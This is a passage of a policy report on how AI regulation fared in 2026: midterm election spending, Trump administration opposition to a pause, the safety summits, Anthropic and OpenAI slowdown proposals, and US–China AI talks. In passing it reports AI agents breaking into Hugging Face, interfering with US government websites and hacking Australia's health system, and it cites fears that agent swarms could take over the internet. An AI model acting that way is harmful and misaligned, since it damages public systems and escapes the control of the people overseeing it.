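Two governors moved to regulate AI after the ban was announced, though neither is known to have cited it. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and four days later Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan for regulation. Both moves also followed Coxon's resignation, and ABC News attributes the rush of such plans to candidates preparing for the 2028 presidential race.

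Casar's skinny bill could provide a fairer test. If Republicans support it in 2027 and say they prefer it to the broader ban, the broader ban will have had some of the effect Ganglani expects.

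## Political opposition and the 2026 midterm elections

President Trump could veto any ban that Congress passed, and in September 2026 he said the danger it would address was a hoax. He and the AI industry's campaign groups oppose a halt and most other binding regulation, and did so well before that month's warnings of extinction. Many of the candidates the industry backed lost in the November 2026 midterm elections, but the campaigns focused much more on data centres, jobs and electricity bills than on human survival.

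### The charges and the replies

On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Trump wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centres. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He had been milder the day before, when he blamed "negative forces" for predictions that he said would not come true (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that train AI, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarmism.

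Ryan Cooper, a left-wing commentator, made a more serious version of the charge. He mocked "strange nerds distributing imaginary stories on the internet" and asked for evidence in *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, offered some in *AI Under Control* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in, AI agents that interfered with American government departments' websites, and others that hacked Australia's public health system. These incidents show that developers can lose control of their systems, so this part of the fear is not a hoax. They are much weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, so Cooper's request for evidence still applies to that claim.

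**Some critics say the panic over AI was manufactured.** David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials (Basu (2026), *I am the Hoax Buster*). When warnings spread online in September, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The commentator Leslie Eastman made the same charge against marchers (Eastman (2026), *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets*).

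Senator Bernie Sanders believes the industry's warnings. He told reporters that if company leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products (Roll Call). Coordination could explain why several warnings came out in the same fortnight, but it cannot explain the July break-in, which OpenAI had every reason to avoid. The street protests also do not look like the work of a rich organisation, since PauseAI's British group runs on about £100,000 a year.

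The charge that fear of AI serves big companies or a few funders has more substance. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn about AI. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the political money on each side. A large company may well find such rules easier to comply with than a small competitor does.

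The charge fits campaigns for a halt much less well, because a halt would stop Anthropic's main business. Some people who want one openly criticise the company. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving as saying that progress should stop now, "starting unilaterally with Anthropic and/or OpenAI". Trump's own argument also counts against the charge. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", but rules that strict could hardly be meant to protect those leaders' profits.

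**Opponents of a halt argue that it would hand the lead to China.** Trump said China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI, and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Doescher (2026) agreed in a piece for the conservative Washington Examiner, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*. Sanders and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, replied that Trump should negotiate limits with Xi Jinping. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants a slower pace but not a halt, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

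A joint agreement would answer the objection if China kept to it. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would start without such an agreement, so the objection still applies to it, but how strongly depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the United States is. Trump says the country leads China "by a lot". If so, a short pause would do less harm than he implies. The public gives the race less weight than he does. In the AP-NORC survey of September, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) also reports that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

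The word "doomer" helps opponents make all four charges at once. It first referred to people who think extinction is likely, but Doescher's column uses it in a debate about company heads who were asking for regulation and a slower pace. Used this way, the word groups Amodei, who rejects a halt, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide one. An opponent can then respond to a request for audits as if it were a request to shut the industry down.

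### Industry money and the fight over state laws

The organised opposition has mostly fought state AI laws, none of which would have halted development. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

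In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them.

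Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026. Its largest expense was $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's disclosure law. Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher, but Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the group gained little from Bores's defeat.

Leading the Future was also losing support from its donors. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group raised nothing in the third quarter of the year. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving. The group even spent $200,000 on a Republican who had co-sponsored a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the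 industry's change of tactics to a backlash in both parties.

Opponents of the industry groups ended up spending more than they did. Gage counts $27.9 million from industry groups by 6 November and $44.4 million from their opponents, or $72.3 million in total. White's figures in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) imply a similar total. She puts spending by the cryptocurrency and AI industries' super PACs at $250 million, $170 million of it from cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million.

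The industry's groups found it harder to raise money as extinction warnings grew louder, which suggests that the warnings did not backfire among donors. This doesn't show support for a halt, however, because little of the money raised by the groups' opponents came from people who want one. Public First wants binding rules, while Guardrails Alliance, whose backers include AI workers and teachers' unions, objects mainly to who controls AI.

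### What the candidates talked about

Democrats won at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a briefing for companies by the law firm WilmerHale. The briefing found that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots.

Data centres were the dominant AI issue in the campaigns. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centres. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction, but Hashim and colleagues present it as a striking exception.

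Data centres were a prominent issue in three big races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and in Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted, whom he called "the face of data centers" (Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026)). In South Carolina's Senate race, Annie Andrews beat Darline Graham, whom she nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

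AI probably did not decide any of the three. Voters were also angry about high prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. He writes for Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to AI safety, so he had some reason to credit AI with a larger role. Two news outlets with no side in the campaign gave AI a larger but still partial role. Chow (2026) wrote in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

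The polls seem to conflict until one looks at the questions.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% picked AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres affected your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

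Few voters thought of AI first, but many agreed it mattered once a pollster mentioned it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% would include voters worried only about their electricity bills. None of these figures is directly comparable with June's, when 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. They also do not show that the summer's incidents made extinction a voting issue.

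The ballot measures are the clearest case of people voting on AI itself. By Gage's count, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Restrictions on that scale might slow AI development more than any law that campaigners for a halt have won, though residents were mostly concerned about their own towns.

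### How the campaign groups fared

| Group | Position | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Industry | Lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina; won Florida's 25th district and safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules | Its four leading Democrats won; four of its five leading Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Against candidates close to the industry | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

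Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as quoted in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future did badly that night, though sources disagree about how badly. Gage lists three competitive races that the group lost, whereas Hashim says that South Carolina was the only competitive race it entered.

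Candidates' party explains most of the pattern. Public First supported candidates of both parties who favoured safety rules. The Democrats it backed won, while the Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, which suggests that party mattered more to voters than which group funded a candidate.

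Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with 11 wins out of 11, but both groups opposed Husted, so the wins involved only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The tenth was the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, whose defeat is more interesting because a swing to the Democrats cannot explain it. Guardrails Alliance had said it would target candidates of both parties (Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*), but one race is too few to show that its spending affects results.

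### A candidate who ran on a halt

El-Sayed campaigned for a halt to advanced AI and won. His plan, released on 13 October, called for a pause on training and releasing the most powerful systems until independent scientists certified them as safe. He also wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves itself, and said his plan built on the Sanders–Casar bill and went further. He told voters that the odds of AI ending humanity within a decade might be as high as 10%. His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, dismissed such concerns as "fearmongering" and had about $1 million in support from a pro-AI group.

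El-Sayed came to this position late. In June, when candidates in the Democratic primary were disputing AI policy, he cited the risk of "human demise" but proposed public ownership of AI companies (Gibbons (2026), *Abdul El-Sayed calls for public ownership of AI*). In September, as the nominee, he was still proposing to regulate them like public utilities (Roth (2026), *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*). So he won the nomination without calling for a halt, and added that demand three weeks before a general election in which Democrats won almost everywhere they competed hard.

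His victory shows that a candidate can call for a halt and still win in a closely contested state, which nobody knew before. The result alone is not enough to tell whether this position won him any votes. Comparing his vote share with those of other Democrats on the same Michigan ballot would give better evidence, although they differed from him on much besides AI.

### Did the warnings create the opposition?

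Any serious regulation would probably have met most of this opposition. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025. The attempt to override state laws and the launch of Leading the Future both came before Yudkowsky's book and the 2025 call for a prohibition. The 2023 pause letter came earlier and may have made some investors wary, but they spent their money opposing a disclosure law. The cryptocurrency industry is not accused of threatening human survival, yet its super PACs spent more than twice as much on the midterms as all the AI groups combined.

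The warnings changed how opponents argued by giving them "doomers" to attack. Trump's posts calling the danger a hoax came within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. But his policy did not harden along with his language. Two weeks later he signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies. In October his new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risk that covers control of the models.

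The most likely harm to the campaign is that its cause now looks partisan, because a halt would still need Republican support. Doescher described Democrats as marching "in lockstep" behind the heads of the AI companies, and most of the Republicans Public First supported will not be in Congress.

AI laws that stop short of a pause or ban now have better prospects. The midterm results disrupted Republican plans to override state AI laws, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas about how companies test their models. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump may sign it. Neither predicts a pause on frontier development or a ban on superintelligence.

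## Diplomacy from Bletchley to the US–China dialogue

Many campaigners for a halt want an international ban, with a way to check that countries comply. Since 2023, governments have discussed the danger of advanced AI at summits, in the UN Security Council and in talks between Presidents Trump and Xi. By December 2026 they had agreed on warnings, further talks and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on any limit on development.

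### The summits that followed the 2023 letters

Rishi Sunak announced the first AI safety summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. At Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named both misuse and problems of control as dangers. The declaration does not mention extinction or a pause. The signatories agreed to study the risks together and left each government to choose its own rules.

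Sunak had quoted the extinction statement in a speech the week before, but he had talked with company heads about existential threats before the statement came out, so it probably strengthened an interest he already had. The evidence that the pause letter had influence is weaker, since the declaration doesn't include its main demand.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced commitments closer to the halt campaigners wanted. Sixteen companies promised to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promises were voluntary, however, and each company set its own threshold. PauseAI UK later accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at the summit.

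After Seoul, the summits moved away from safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates there he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The February 2026 meeting in New Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. Campaigners had helped put catastrophic risk on the agenda at Bletchley, but they could not keep it the top priority at these later summits.

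### Warnings from inside the companies

The pressure that revived the subject in 2026 came largely from people who build AI. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down, because no company or country would do so alone and nobody yet had the technical means to slow everyone at once. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

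Some signatories were blunter in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. The Future of Life Institute had given the same reason for its 2025 call for a prohibition, but the idea is common, so this doesn't show that Schulman took it from there.

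Jacob Coxon aimed his September warning at OpenAI, where he had worked earlier, as well as Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). That month, a leading safety researcher still at Anthropic estimated a 10% chance that AI would "kill all humans" within a decade, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

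### What Amodei and Altman offered

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make each system safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

Amodei proposed three steps, with different conditions:

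1. Each company would give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination raise legal problems, so they would need government support.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

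Altman replied the same day, agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to admit evaluators too (reproduced in the blog post *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). He said OpenAI had been discussing the question for weeks.

Both companies then released new models before their heads spoke at the UN on 23 September, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The releases did not break any promise, because neither man had offered to stop, though they do look hypocritical. Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but each company would still decide for itself what was necessary.

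By the end of November, Amodei had evaluators working inside Anthropic and had made his second step more concrete. He proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. It also delayed a training run by six weeks.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favours a pause.

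| Waiting period | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and the second row describes a generous case in which the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delayed training run has an even smaller effect, two or three days in Lifland's model. He thinks that is slightly too low, because Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime. By this estimate, Anthropic's action falls far short of a halt.

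Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. In September Amodei thought that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If, for illustration, the lead is one year and the safety work takes five, the United States could slow down for one year without falling behind, but would need China's agreement for the other four. On Amodei's timetable, a domestic slowdown might be nearly enough.

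Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. His pause is therefore more conditional than the bans that MIRI and Senator Bernie Sanders want. This condition also partly addresses the objection that a pause would give China the lead, though a rival could use the negotiations to catch up.

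### Did halt advocates win the slowdown calls?

Amodei said two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

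He gave the campaigners no credit. He linked to the 2023 pause letter and said that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he had complained that "some of the least sensible voices" had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

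The bacteria comparison is an objection to only part of the pause letter. The letter's signatories also wanted time to write common safety rules, set up independent audits and create a regulator, none of which required a dangerous model to study. Amodei was asking for versions of all three by the end of 2026. Executives have little reason to credit people who want to shut down their main business, so his silence about them is weaker evidence than what he did say about the break-in.

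Another explanation is commercial. In the Semafor article *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) argues that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. A shared slowdown would save money, but a company that only wanted to spend less could do so without inviting in outside evaluators or telling the UN that its product might endanger humanity.

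The incidents and the speed of progress probably mattered most. The employees' statement mentions only the automation of AI research, which suggests that some pressure for a slowdown would have existed without the break-in. But Amodei seems unlikely to have written his essay in September 2026 if AI had still been as weak as in 2023, however many people had marched. Campaigners had made the idea of slowing down familiar, and may have influenced some of the employees. But they got a slowdown on the companies' terms, from executives who still reject a pause.

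### The Security Council session

France convened the 23 September session. Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, loss of control and misuse, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. Altman's reported requests were more modest than his 2023 proposal for an international agency, even though his warnings had grown stronger.

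Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel on AI, was also due to brief the council. He had signed both the pause letter and the call for a prohibition. The Associated Press report by Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, does not quote him, and the requests that made the news came from the executives.

Britain and France supported international rules, but neither country's foreign minister is reported to have asked for a halt. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right," and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must regulate AI.

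Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, opposed even that much. He said worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global attempts to regulate AI. As a permanent member of the council, the United States can veto any binding resolution, so the council cannot impose binding rules on AI while the United States holds this position.

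China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that all countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and warned against "digital hegemony". He urged them to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Besides American opposition, this is another obstacle to the treaty campaigners want, because inspectors can monitor a few large data centres but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

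### The Trump–Xi summit in Washington

Xi arrived in Washington on the day of the session. In his opening remarks at the summit, he said AI development should always be under human control. On the night of 25 September the White House announced two agreements on AI. The United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and would open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

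The dialogue is about AI in general, despite its name. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government's text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The incident channel is the more practical of the two. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people likened it to the Cold War hotline, but that it was unclear which incidents would trigger it or what form the warnings would take. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt call might stop the Chinese government from mistaking an accident for an act of war, but the channel would not stop the company from training the next model.

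Kratsios wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety while announcing the voluntary accord with American companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

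The channel resembles what Altman asked for at the UN, but his speech cannot have prompted it, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed a notification system with Chinese officials the weekend before. Sanders had urged Trump to negotiate with Xi even earlier, on 15 September, but he wanted a pause and a ban. The dialogue also had a precedent in the talks on AI risk that American and Chinese officials held in Geneva in May 2024. The simplest explanation for the channel is that a summer of incidents made a system for reporting them an obvious step.

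### What came of the dialogue

On 10 November Bessent said that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would help anyone who wanted a treaty, because countries cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure them.

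Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. The meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade, Iran and farming (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and repeated that AI must remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump said afterwards that they both favoured minimal guardrails but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

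The most specific result concerned military AI. Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement extends a principle that Xi and President Biden accepted for nuclear weapons in November 2024. It restricts how armies use AI but not what companies build. It is also very hard to check, since an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program ordered it.

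The subject of the dialogue came up at the highest level by the November deadline. There is no public sign that officials held a separate session by early December, though they may have met privately. There is also no public record of the exchange on testing that Bessent expected. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the summit, Trump again opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but consider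 AI so important to their rivalry that drastic joint action is very difficult.

### From talk to a binding limit

A verified international ban needs at least a defined limit on development, participation by the countries able to exceed it, inspection, and penalties. MIRI's draft treaty contains all four. The table ranks government agreements and proposals by how close they come to such a ban.

| Step | Furthest example | Position in December 2026 |
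|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared warning | Bletchley Declaration | Agreed in 2023 |
| 2. Regular talks | US–China dialogue | Agreed; the leaders discussed AI in November |
| 3. Reporting incidents | US–China channel | Agreed; triggers not defined |
| 4. Restriction on use | Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent |
| 5. Common safety standards | Britain's planned Manchester Compact | Proposed |
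| 6. Binding limit on development | None between governments | The United States is opposed |
| 7. Verified ban | MIRI's draft treaty | Proposed only by campaigners |

Governments have reached the fourth step only as a political understanding between two presidents. The Bletchley Declaration has the widest participation, including both leading AI powers, but it sets no limits and provides for no inspections or penalties. The US–China agreements involve the two countries that MIRI wants to lead its coalition. Of these agreements, the incident channel is the closest to verification because a government would have to disclose something embarrassing, though each side would report on itself. The scale excludes the companies' promise in Seoul, which mentioned stopping development, because no government agreed to enforce it.

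Campaigners can take some hope from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline did not produce the treaty, which diplomats had been negotiating for years. Each country could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are training, so verifying a limit on AI development would require inspectors inside. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to admit them.
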